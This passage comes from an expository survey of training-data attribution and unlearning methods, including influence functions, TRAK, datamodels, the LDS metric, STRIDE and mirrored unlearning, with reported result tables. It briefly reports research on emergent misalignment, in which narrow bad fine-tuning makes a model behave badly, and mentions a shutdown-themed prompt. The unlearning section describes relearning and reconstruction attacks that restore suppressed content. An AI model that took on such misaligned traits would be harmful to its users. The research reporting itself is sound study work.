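The grammar tests consisted of pairs of sentences, one correct and one not. The score for a training sentence was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one, so that anything the two had in common would cancel out. The researchers scored about 5 million sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked ones contained the pattern. The results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, all in percent, were:

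| Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, pattern removed | Pattern in top ten, K-FAC | Pattern in top ten, no curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 85.5 | 76.7 |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0 | 54.0 | 50.9 | 34.5 |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7 | 44.5 | 50.4 | 37.1 |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30.3 | 11.9 |

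Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, so removing the pattern left three of the four at or near chance. Including the curvature helped in every row.

For pronouns like "himself", keyword search scored 100 percent and beat every influence method. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so searching for the difference returns almost only sentences with the right pronoun. Keyword search tied with the best method on the "which" questions and did worse on the other two patterns.

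With a top-ten figure of 30 percent, the other 70 percent are not necessarily mistakes, because most of those sentences had part of the pattern. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help, since it also links a pronoun to a boy. William Dai and colleagues found that removing such indirectly related sentences damages a model's grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores find sentences with a known property, but did not retrain without the ten top-scored sentences, so neither the hits nor the misses are proven causes.

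#### Facts

The researchers ran the same test on facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A model counted as knowing a fact if it ranked the right answer above all other options in three phrasings. They looked only at facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in the training text. To filter out a fact, they removed every sentence that contained both names, and every sentence that contained one of them unless that name was too common.

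The influence methods did much worse here. At most 35 percent of their top ten sentences contained both names in Common Corpus, and at most 26 percent did in Wikipedia. TrackStar, a method built for large-scale attribution, did slightly better than K-FAC on facts and worse on grammar. In the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names. Other high-ranked sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a step that puts all gradients on the same scale, which inflates the weight of a name in a very short sentence.

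Removing the supporting sentences also had surprisingly little effect on the models' accuracy, which fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for Common Corpus and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for Wikipedia.

These net losses are small because the filtered models gained facts as well as losing them. The full Common Corpus model got about 113 of the 601 facts right. The filtered model got 52 of those wrong, but it also got about 30 right that the full model had missed. In the Wikipedia test, the filtered model lost 261 of the about 660 facts that the full model got right, and gained roughly 160. Some of the gains come from the multiple-choice format. A model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to pick it as the capital of the Czech Republic, so it may correctly pick Prague.

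Chance probably explains some of the rest, since the researchers trained each model only once and gave the two models their documents in different orders. If so, some of the 52 and 261 lost facts did not depend on the removed sentences, and an attribution method that ranked other sentences higher was correct. The poor scores on facts would then reflect a mix of bad attribution and facts with no clear source. The models may also have got many answers right by association, for instance because Paris appears in many sentences about capitals.

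#### Using the scores without an answer key

Subtracting one sentence's influence from another's requires a matched wrong answer, but someone tracing a chatbot's reply to its sources has only the reply. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the results for "there are few cars", the "which" questions and the facts stayed much the same. For "himself" and "anymore", the ranking no longer reliably found the pattern.

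The method of calculation also matters. The researchers found almost no difference between K-FAC and EK-FAC. But when they applied the curvature with the shortcut that Grosse and colleagues had used to process many queries at once, the rankings agreed much less with the others, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. They tested this on only 16 pairs of sentences per pattern. The share of correct sentences in the top ten changed by at most 6 points, so a different calculation may find a similar proportion of relevant sentences but name different ones, which would be a serious problem for a scheme that pays the people who wrote the top ten.

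These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. For "himself", the share of top-ranked sentences with the full pattern was highest in the models trained on the least text. This fits the trend Grosse and colleagues saw, in which larger models draw on less literal matches. If the trend continues, it will become harder to check influence scores by looking for an obvious connection between a source and an output.

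### Tracing a trait instead of a reply

The query in an influence calculation is usually one piece of text, and its exact words shape its gradient. A developer who wants to know why a model flatters its users may get back training examples that happen to share phrases with one flattering reply. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, published in February, replaced the reply with a *concept vector*. This is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. If $a(x)$ is the activity in one layer on input $x$, and $v$ is the direction, the score of a training example becomes

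$$\nabla_\theta \big(v \cdot a(x)\big)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

It estimates how much the example strengthened the trait, whatever words the trait appears in.

They tested this on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure computer code or wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They built four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half bad, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on them. Another AI model rated how "evil" the trained model's answers were. They then ranked the training examples, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained and rated the new model.

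Concept influence reduced the trait most on all four sets and used the same amount of compute as ordinary influence functions. The researchers retrained the model each time, so the results are direct evidence that the chosen groups of examples mattered.

Two simplifications made the calculation much faster. The first ignores the curvature and the details of how weights affect activity, and compares $v$ with the change in the model's activity that an example pushes toward. The second also drops the model's own reply from the comparison, leaving only $v \cdot a(z)$, which measures how strongly the training example itself shows the trait. For 1,000 examples, the second version took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, and in many settings it worked about as well.

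By that point the formula measures resemblance, as the model represents it, rather than estimating what training did. The retraining shows that this resemblance is a useful guide in these cases, but the cases were favorable because half of each fine-tuning set was bad on purpose and the trait was known in advance. Kowal and colleagues point out that the fastest version can also flag examples that merely look like what the model already writes, and removing those would change little.

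## TRAK and other predictors of retraining

An influence function uses one finished model to estimate how that model would have behaved if trained on different data. The obvious alternative is to train many models on different datasets and compare them to see which examples mattered. That is too expensive for a commercial language model, but researchers have done it for small ones, and they now judge cheaper methods, such as TRAK, by how well they predict the results of real retraining.

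### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers. They chose a target picture, trained a classifier on a random half of the training images, and measured its *margin* on the target, which is its score for the right label minus its highest score for a wrong one. They repeated this with many random halves. Then they fitted a linear function that predicts the margin from nothing except the list of images included:

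$$g(S') = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i$$

Here $S'$ is the subset and $w_i$ is the weight of training image $i$. If $w_i$ is positive, classifiers trained on image $i$ tended to label the target more confidently. The researchers call this function a *datamodel*, and each target image needs its own.

CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, has 50,000 training images, so each datamodel has 50,000 weights to estimate. The researchers trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the training images and used the same classifiers to estimate the datamodel for every target. Training took about a week on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, which could train 40,000 classifiers a day. Including other subset sizes and a second image collection, they trained about four million classifiers. Even 300,000 classifiers were too few for an ordinary fit, so the researchers had to add a penalty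 that pushes most weights to zero. With the penalty, 10,000 classifiers gave better predictions than 300,000 gave without it.

On new random halves of the training set, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 freshly trained classifiers. The weights also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, with a correlation of 0.96. For each of 300 target images, the researchers searched for the smallest group of training images whose removal would make classifiers mislabel the target. They estimated that removing 250 images or fewer would be enough for about half the targets, and fewer than 40 for a fifth. Retraining confirmed more than 90 percent of these estimates.

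So an output that copies nothing can still depend on a small, identifiable group of sources. But the outputs here were labels from small classifiers, and CIFAR-10 is tiny compared with a chatbot's training data.

### How TRAK works

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) designed *TRAK* to make similar predictions from a handful of trained models. It replaces the network with a much simpler model, for which statisticians already had a formula that gives the effect of removing a training example.

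They begin by choosing a number to explain. For a classifier that gives the right answer probability $p$, they use the log-odds:

$$f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The training loss, $-\log p$, then equals $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, which is the loss of logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. This turns a problem with a thousand possible labels into a single yes-or-no problem, but the scores then concern only the probability of one given answer. A paragraph of text also requires a rule for combining its tokens, such as adding their log-odds.

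Next they *linearize* the network, which means treating $f$ as a straight-line function of the weights near their final values $\theta^*$:

$$\hat f(z; \theta) = f(z; \theta^*) + \nabla f(z; \theta^*)^\top (\theta - \theta^*)$$

This linear approximation treats the network as a logistic regression in which each training example is represented only by its gradient. It works if retraining would leave the weights close to their current values, but may be inaccurate if they would change a lot.

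The gradients are far too long to store for every example, so the third step multiplies each one by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list. A classical theorem guarantees that this roughly preserves the products between gradients, which are all the later steps use. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) ran TRAK on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and cut each gradient to 2,048 numbers. The compression adds some error, and a different table of random numbers gives slightly different scores.

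The fourth step applies the known formula for logistic regression, with two terms left out because they made little difference in practice. The score of training example $i$ for the output $z$ is

$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1 - p_i)$$

where $\phi$ is a compressed gradient, $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer on example $i$. The formula closely resembles an influence function, with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ in place of the curvature. It needs no retraining for each removed example, but its last factor causes trouble. If the model gives example $i$ a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so an example that the model has learned perfectly counts for almost nothing. Memorized pages are examples of exactly this kind.

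Averaging over several models, each trained on a different random half of the data, reduces that problem. Suppose models give the right answer on a page a probability of 0.99 if they trained on it and 0.35 if they didn't. The average of $1 - p_i$ is then 0.33. Averaging also smooths out random differences between training runs. Park and colleagues chose random halves partly to handle duplicates. If the data contains two copies of an example, about a quarter of the halves contain neither. If it contains a hundred, practically every half contains some, and averaging no longer helps.

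Finally, TRAK sets small scores to zero, on the assumption that each output depends on only a few training examples. This step suits outputs with a few strong sources better than those with thousands of weak ones. In tests on image classifiers and a small language model, TRAK's predictions were about as good as those of datamodels and took, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation.

### The linear datamodeling score

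To compare methods, Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS). An engineer picks random subsets of the training data, retrains on each and records the output. For each subset, the engineer also adds up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation}\left(f(S_j),\; \sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\right) \quad \text{over the subsets } S_1, \dots, S_m$$

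Suppose the training data consist of four examples, A, B, C and D, and a method gives them scores of 4, 3, 1 and −2 for a certain answer. The engineer retrains on four pairs:

| Training set | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of the answer after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A and C | 5 | 2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| B and D | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C and D | −1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

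The differences between the ranks are 1, 1, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 6, so the usual formula gives a rank correlation of $1 - 6 \times 6 / (4 \times 15) = 0.4$. A perfect method would score 1, and one that assigned random scores would average 0. In practice the test needs many more subsets. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves, trained five models on each, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 outputs.

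#### Reading a score of 0.1 or 0.4

Vary and colleagues found that predicted and actual results roughly follow a joint bell curve. If so, a method with an LDS of 0.4 will put two random training sets in the right order about 64 percent of the time. With an LDS of 0.1, the figure is 53 percent, barely better than chance. Zhao and colleagues' patch scores reached an LDS of 13.9 percent on celebrity faces, or 0.139 on this scale, which means they would order the two sets correctly about 55 percent of the time.

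A score of 0.1, averaged over enough outputs and subsets, can still show that a method predicts the effects of training data better than chance. That may be enough for a developer who pools thousands of attribution scores to choose better training data, but it doesn't justify telling an author that her article contributed to a particular answer. Even a score of 0.4 leaves more than four fifths of the variation between training sets unexplained. The LDS also compares only ranks, so multiplying every attribution by 1,000 doesn't change it, and a high LDS doesn't make a method fit for calculating payments.

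A high average LDS can also hide the failure that matters most to an author, which is missing the influence of their own page. Suppose one page raises the measured output by 1, another 5,000 documents each raise it by 0.05, and 5,000 more each lower it by 0.05. Across random halves of the collection, the page accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in the output, because the small effects together cause much more. A method that scores the 10,000 other documents correctly but misses the page entirely gets an LDS of about 0.98, while a method that finds only the page gets about 0.2. The LDS measures how well a method predicts the effect of random changes to the whole collection, so it can be high even when the method is wrong about the page.

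#### Noise in the score

The LDS has errors of its own. Vary and colleagues traced one to the randomness of training. The score should compare predictions with the average output over many training runs, but engineers can afford only a few runs per subset. This pulls the measured correlation towards zero:

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of the variance from random training to the variance from the choice of subset. For a typical output of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, $\lambda$ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score only about 0.77 with the usual five runs per subset and about 0.48 with one. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, $\lambda$ was 0.39, so a perfect method would score only slightly below 1 with five runs.

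The researchers estimated $\lambda$ from as few as two runs per subset and corrected for it. In their tests, this reproduced the usual five-run score with a half to a fifth as many retrained models. They also corrected a separate bias from using few subsets, and 32 subsets then gave the same accuracy as 96.

Noise shrinks the scores of all methods in the same test by about the same factor, so it affects the scores more than the ranking. Scores from different tests are harder to compare. The corrected score also overstates how well a method predicts a single model. A method with a corrected score of 1 predicts the average of many training runs perfectly, but on these CIFAR-10 classifiers its predictions would have a correlation of about 0.48 with the results of single runs. The rest of the variation is chance, which no attribution to sources can explain.

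### Following the training path

TRAK and influence functions examine finished models, while another group of methods uses records from training. TracIn, from 2020, takes several copies of the model saved during training, computes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the output's gradient at each, and adds up the results. This captures the example's direct effect on the output but ignores how later training changed that effect.

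More careful methods also follow the push through the rest of the run. If the model used example $z$ at step $s$, the estimated change in the loss on an output $y$ from skipping the example at that step is

$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(y; \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z; \theta_s)$$

The last term is the push. The bracket accounts for how each later step altered it, where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the curvature on that step's data. The first term converts the result into an effect on the output. The formula resembles the ledger of training updates, but it approximately corrects for how each update changes the later ones. SOURCE, from 2024, makes this practical to compute by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

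*MAGIC* (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, calculates the derivative through an entire recorded training run almost exactly. When the researchers dropped a random 1 percent of the data and retrained, its LDS was close to 1, while the other methods often scored below 0.4. Its LDS fell when they dropped 20 percent. This suggests that the remaining error comes from treating a large change as linear, since the derivative is nearly exact. The method has to work back through the whole training run for each output it explains, which would take a great deal of computation for a commercial model.

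Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, published in May, examined where methods of this kind go wrong. The largest avoidable error was a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which carries forward running averages of past gradients and rescales each weight's update. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both with actual retraining that left one example out of one step:

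| Model | Step size | Correlation with retraining, old formula | Correlation, AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (digits) | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image classifier (digits) | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters (instructions) | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
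| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters (instructions) | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

These correlations measure the effects of single examples at single steps, so they aren't comparable with LDS values. With the right formula, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the step size and with the amount of training after the example. For examples used near the end of a run, the ranking was almost perfect.

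This is discouraging for pretraining, which has long runs and usually larger steps than fine-tuning. Path methods should trace a document used in the last stage of fine-tuning much more reliably than a web page from the first week of pretraining. The largest model Deng and colleagues tested was the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and they tested it only in fine-tuning.

### STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, June 2026) uses small add-ons to a finished model instead of weight gradients. The researchers take many overlapping random subsets of the model's training data and train one add-on for each. The add-on shifts the model's internal activity so that it predicts that subset better, while a penalty discourages changes elsewhere. Each add-on stands in for a model retrained with more emphasis on its subset. To explain an output, they switch on each add-on in turn and record how much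 the loss on that output changes.

That gives at most 1,000 measurements for scoring as many as 11.4 million training examples, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. They choose a *sparse* set, with nearly all scores zero, using a signal-processing technique that can find the right scores if only about 50 examples matter. The typical output had 53 to 56 examples with nonzero scores.

To test the method, they pretrained four language models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters, on 2.7 billion to 18.2 billion tokens. For each size, they measured the LDS with 256 subsets, each holding about 30 percent of the data, and averaged it over 500 outputs:

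| Method | 286 million | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's internal activity (RDS) | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.074 |
| Keyword matching (TF-IDF) | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| General text similarity (GTE) | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| Influence functions on compressed gradients (LoGRA) | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Network trained to predict influence from text (AirRep) | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Too slow to run |
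| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

STRIDE came first at every size and took 9.9 hours for the largest model, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGRA. But its score of 0.167 is low. By the same bell-curve reasoning, STRIDE would put two random training sets in the right order about 56 percent of the time. The scores also varied widely between outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.131 at the largest size, so perhaps one output in ten scored below zero. Noise from retraining may explain part of the shortfall. But with one run per subset, a true score of 0.4 would shrink to 0.167 only if randomness in training caused nearly five times as much variation as the choice of data.

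In a second, less encouraging test, Dagli and colleagues gave each model one extra training step on the 10, 20 or 50 examples that STRIDE had ranked highest for an output, and compared the result with a step on random examples. The difference in log probability per token ranged from −0.0125 to +0.0055. Whether a positive or a negative difference counts as success, the chosen examples had hardly more effect than random ones.

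They also ran a test with known sources. They fine-tuned a small model on web text into which they had inserted 100 copies each of a few dozen math problems. The model then solved 82 to 90 percent of these problems, compared with about 11 percent of similar ones, so the source of its success was clear. For each problem, they counted a method as successful if the inserted problem's score was among the 100 highest or 100 lowest of about 22,600. LoGRA succeeded 62 percent of the time, STRIDE 33 percent, and the two together 74 percent. In one model, 12 of LoGRA's 27 successes were among the lowest scores, so it had scored the true source as working strongly against the answer.

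The text-based AirRep found 92 percent of the inserted problems. It found them just as often when the model had failed to memorize them, so it was detecting identical text, whether or not training on that text had any effect.

The document ranked as most influential can look odd. When OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, completed the prompt "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal, STRIDE gave the top rank to advice for federal contractors about a US government shutdown. The shared wording may be the only connection. For a prompt about the chemical symbol for gold, the top source was far more plausible: a page with gold's atomic mass and the origin of its name. Without retraining, nobody can tell whether either document affected the model.

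### The assumption that shares add up

All these methods predict the effect of a group by adding up the scores of its members. This assumes that each source contributes a fixed amount to an output, whatever else is in the training data. *Datamodels* builds this assumption into its formula, influence functions imply it by using a linear approximation, and Dagli and colleagues state it as an assumption that may fail for memorized text. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that attribution to groups often relies on it.

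Overdetermined outputs have no such amounts. Take again the hundred web pages that state a fact, any 20 of which are enough to teach it. If an engineer fits a datamodel to the output, which is 1 when the model knows the fact and 0 when it doesn't, the weights depend on how much of the data each random subset contains:

| Share of the data in each subset | Weight of one page | Sum of the hundred weights |
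|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 20 percent | 0.099 | 9.9 |
| 30 percent | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 50 percent | 0.000 | 0.0 |

The true effect of all the pages together is 1. With random halves, almost every subset contains at least 20 of the pages, so the model almost always knows the fact and the pages seem irrelevant. With random fifths, a typical subset contains about 20, so a single page often determines whether the model knows the fact. The datamodel fitted on fifths predicts an output of about 8.5 for the full training set, although the output can't exceed 1. Averaging a page's weight over every possible subset size, from none of the data to all of it, would give exactly 1/100, the page's Shapley value. Real models learn more gradually, so the weights would change less abruptly, but they would still depend on the subset size. Ilyas and colleagues found something similar with real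 classifiers: datamodels fitted at different subset sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

The correlation of 0.99 for random halves is compatible with this. A random half of a large collection contains close to half of almost every kind of document, and nearly any smooth relationship looks like a straight line over such a narrow range. Removing everything by one author, or every page that states a fact, can take the training data far outside that range.

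One remedy is to group the pages before fitting the datamodel. If the engineer includes or excludes the hundred pages as a block, the datamodel correctly gives the block a weight of 1 instead of dividing that weight among the pages. This would suit an author whose work appears on many websites, provided that someone can first find all the copies, quotations and summaries that belong in the block.

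## Unlearning as a test of where an output came from

Suppose a novelist has found every copy, quotation and summary of her book in a model's training data. Retraining the model without them would show whether its answers depend on the book, but no developer will repeat a commercial training run for one author. The developer might instead offer to make the finished model forget the book, which researchers call *unlearning*. If the model can no longer write a scene it could write before, the novelist will probably conclude that the scene came from her book.

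That conclusion is sound if unlearning has the same effect as retraining, but the methods practical for large models often have a different effect.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is *exact* if it produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A developer can retrain from scratch on the remaining data, or train separate models on separate portions of the data and combine them, so that a deletion affects only one of them. The MIT ensembles, whose members Dai and Gifford could switch off, used a similar idea. A commercial chatbot is usually a single network, so of the two methods only retraining from scratch is available.

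Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, so "equivalent" has to refer to probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard definition. Let $A(D \setminus S)$ be the weights that result from training on the data $D$ without the part $S$, and let $U$ be the weights after unlearning $S$. For every set $R$ of possible weights,

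$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with $A(D \setminus S)$ and $U$ swapped. Unlearning is exact when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, no result is more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other. The same limit applies to anything the model writes, because the weights determine the probability of every output. With a guarantee like this, the disappearance of a scene would be almost as informative as retraining.

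*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the finished model, usually by briefly training it further. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey, it has become the dominant approach for large models, though most of the methods for them have no formal guarantee. A common one is *gradient ascent*, which reverses training by moving the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the unwanted text. Another, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), changes the model's internal activity. In an example from *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a model should forget that someone's father was a florist and mother a game developer. RMU pushes the internal activity for every word of that text towards the same random point, so the model can no longer use the earlier words to predict the later ones. A model that had never read the text would not be expected to react to it this way.

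### From a missing output to a source

Even after exact unlearning, a model can often still produce the same output. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a model trained to recognize shapes. The developer removes one star and two circles from the training data and retrains. The new model still recognizes the two circles, because it learned about circles from the many that remain, but it no longer recognizes the star. They point out that if a model has not memorized any of the data to be forgotten, the correct way to remove that data's influence is to leave the model unchanged.

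An unlearning method that makes the model fail on those circles has therefore removed too much. Anyone who used it to trace sources would wrongly conclude that the model's knowledge of circles came from those two. This is usual for generalized outputs, where no single source makes much difference.

Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of particular examples *untraining*, and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept that the examples represent. The two aims need different methods and different tests. Suppose a developer applies an unlearning method to twenty Impressionist landscapes by one living painter, and the model can no longer paint Impressionist landscapes. If the method generalized from her twenty pictures to the whole style, the result is little evidence that the model learned the style from her. The developer could check by unlearning twenty Impressionist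 landscapes by another painter. If the model loses the style again, the tests don't trace it to either painter in particular.

The choice of target matters for the same reason. On some benchmarks, *Forget What Comes Next* measures success against a model retrained without the data. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, it instead aims for 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. That target makes sense for safety, but a model retrained without one set of documents might score well above 25 percent because of what it learned from the others.

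### Damage to neighboring knowledge

The inference also requires that unlearning one source doesn't change the effects of other sources. *Hubble* (2025) tested this on language models with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers had inserted book passages and short biographies into one model's training data, each a randomly chosen number of times, and trained a second model the same way without them. They could therefore compare the unlearned model with one that had never seen the texts.

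The researchers took the texts they had inserted 256 times, tried to make the model forget half of them, and checked whether it still remembered the other half. Ideally, the resulting model would match the twin on the first half and the original model on the second. They tried three methods, including RMU, with many settings, and none achieved this. All three damaged the model's memory of the texts it was supposed to keep, even though the researchers had chosen at random which texts to insert how often. Someone trying to trace an output, who unlearned one passage and saw the model get worse at reciting another, could easily mistake this damage for evidence that the two passages were linked.

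Standard general tests can miss this kind of harm. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports that these tests did not detect severe losses of harmless knowledge close to an unlearned topic in biology or computer security.

### Models that refuse

A model may also stop producing an output because unlearning has taught it to refuse. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained small Qwen models to forget particular subjects, using reinforcement learning with different rewards. They scored the results on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting real-world knowledge, and had an AI judge read the models' answers to separate questions. The table shows the median results over ten subjects for the model with 3 billion parameters. A more negative score means more forgetting:

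| What the reward favored | Change in RWKU forgetting score | Answers that refused or avoided the question | Answers that gave away the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out listed words | −0.316 | 73 percent | 33 percent |
| Leaving out listed words without refusing | −0.217 | 33 percent | 45 percent |
| Refusing | −0.261 | 100 percent | 0 percent |

Judged by benchmark score, the model that refused everything had forgotten only slightly more than the one that still revealed the facts in almost half its answers. Adding a fourth reward, for useful answers that avoid the facts, also lowered the score, and the resulting model revealed the facts only about 2 percent of the time. The score can't distinguish a model that refuses everything from one that still reveals the facts or one that answers usefully without them. Even when a model doesn't reveal the facts, that doesn't show where they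 had come from.

### When suppressed content returns

If unlearning had removed the content from the weights, a little further training on something else should not bring it back, but it often does. In an experiment in *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning reduced a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on a set of facts to zero. Fine-tuning on 10 or 30 percent of those facts then restored much of its accuracy on the rest, and in most cases even training on harmless material restored some. *BLUR* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on loosely related text brought content back for all three unlearning methods it tested, and that closely related text brought back more. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of a model's performance on a test of hazardous biology, and none of the methods tested prevented this.

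According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning easily reverses unlearning because current methods mostly change the main directions in which a model's internal activity varies and leave the minor directions almost untouched.

The strongest experiment on this question is in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on the English alone. The English-only model was a perfect target for unlearning Korean, so they trained the bilingual model to copy its predictions on text in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same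 predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had therefore kept some trace of Korean that did not show in its predictions.

How much this matters depends on which sense of "derived from" is meant. For counterfactual dependence, Lee and colleagues' bilingual model was a good stand-in for one that had never seen Korean, even though it still held traces of the language. But they made it by copying a retrained model, and unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Without a retrained model to copy or compare with, nobody can tell whether a suppressed model behaves as it would have without the source.

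The return of suppressed content is useful evidence of copying. In the *Erase or Hide?* experiment, the fine-tuning text did not contain the facts that came back, so the weights must have encoded them all along. An author whose text a developer claims to have removed could run a similar test. Because some passages are easy to guess, she would also need to fine-tune a model that was never trained on the text, for comparison. If the developer's model recovered the text faster, that would show that its weights still held the text, but not which copy the model had learned from.

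*TRACE* (2026) makes a similar comparison using an attack that tries to reconstruct removed texts. After retraining, the attack recovered 5 percent of them exactly. After approximate unlearning, it recovered 28 to 51 percent, depending on how much access the attacker had.

### Unlearning the output instead

Researchers who want to trace an output usually can't unlearn every training example in turn, even approximately. Instead, they can make the model unlearn the output and check which training examples it then performs worse on.

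Unlearning an output might help trace it to training examples because the influence function formula gives the same number when the example and the output are swapped, since its curvature matrix is symmetric. To a first approximation, unlearning a training example would therefore raise the loss on the output as much as unlearning the output would raise the loss on the example. Researchers call this the *mirrored influence hypothesis*. The method needs only one round of unlearning per output, followed by one loss calculation for each training example. It has the same limits as the formula in predicting what retraining would do.

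Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, developed a version called MUCS at Sony. They copy the trained image generator and continue training the copy on its usual data, while also raising its loss on the generated picture $\hat z$:

$$L_{\text{train}} - 0.2 \times \min\big(L(\hat z),\, L_{\text{null}}\big)$$

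Here $L_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of an untrained network. The cap keeps the copy from becoming worse than random on the picture, which would damage everything else, and training stops when the loss reaches 95 percent of the cap. Each training image then gets the score

$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{|L_2| + |L_1|}$$

averaged over 100 samples of random noise, where $L_1$ is the original model's loss on the image and $L_2$ is the copy's. An image whose loss rises from 0.10 to 0.15 scores 0.20, while one whose loss rises from 0.50 to 0.55 scores only 0.05. Both models must see the same noise. With different noise for each, the method's results on one collection fell by 19 percent.

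#### Checking the method by retraining

Serrà and colleagues tested MUCS by retraining. For each of 20 generated pictures, they listed the 2 percent of training images with the highest scores (1,000 images for CIFAR-10). They removed the images on all 20 lists at once, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the pictures again from the same starting noise. They repeated this six times and compared the results with random removals. Pictures generated after random removals looked strikingly similar to the originals, much as models trained on separate halves of a face collection produced similar faces.

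The scores below are roughly the chance that a picture changed more after a method's removals than after random ones, so 0.5 means that the method did no better than chance:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ArtBench10 (artworks) | COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |
| DAS (gradients) | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| D-TRAK (gradients) | 0.702 | 0.748 | 0.713 |
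| CLIP similarity | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Forward-INF (earlier unlearning method) | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| AbU (earlier unlearning method) | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

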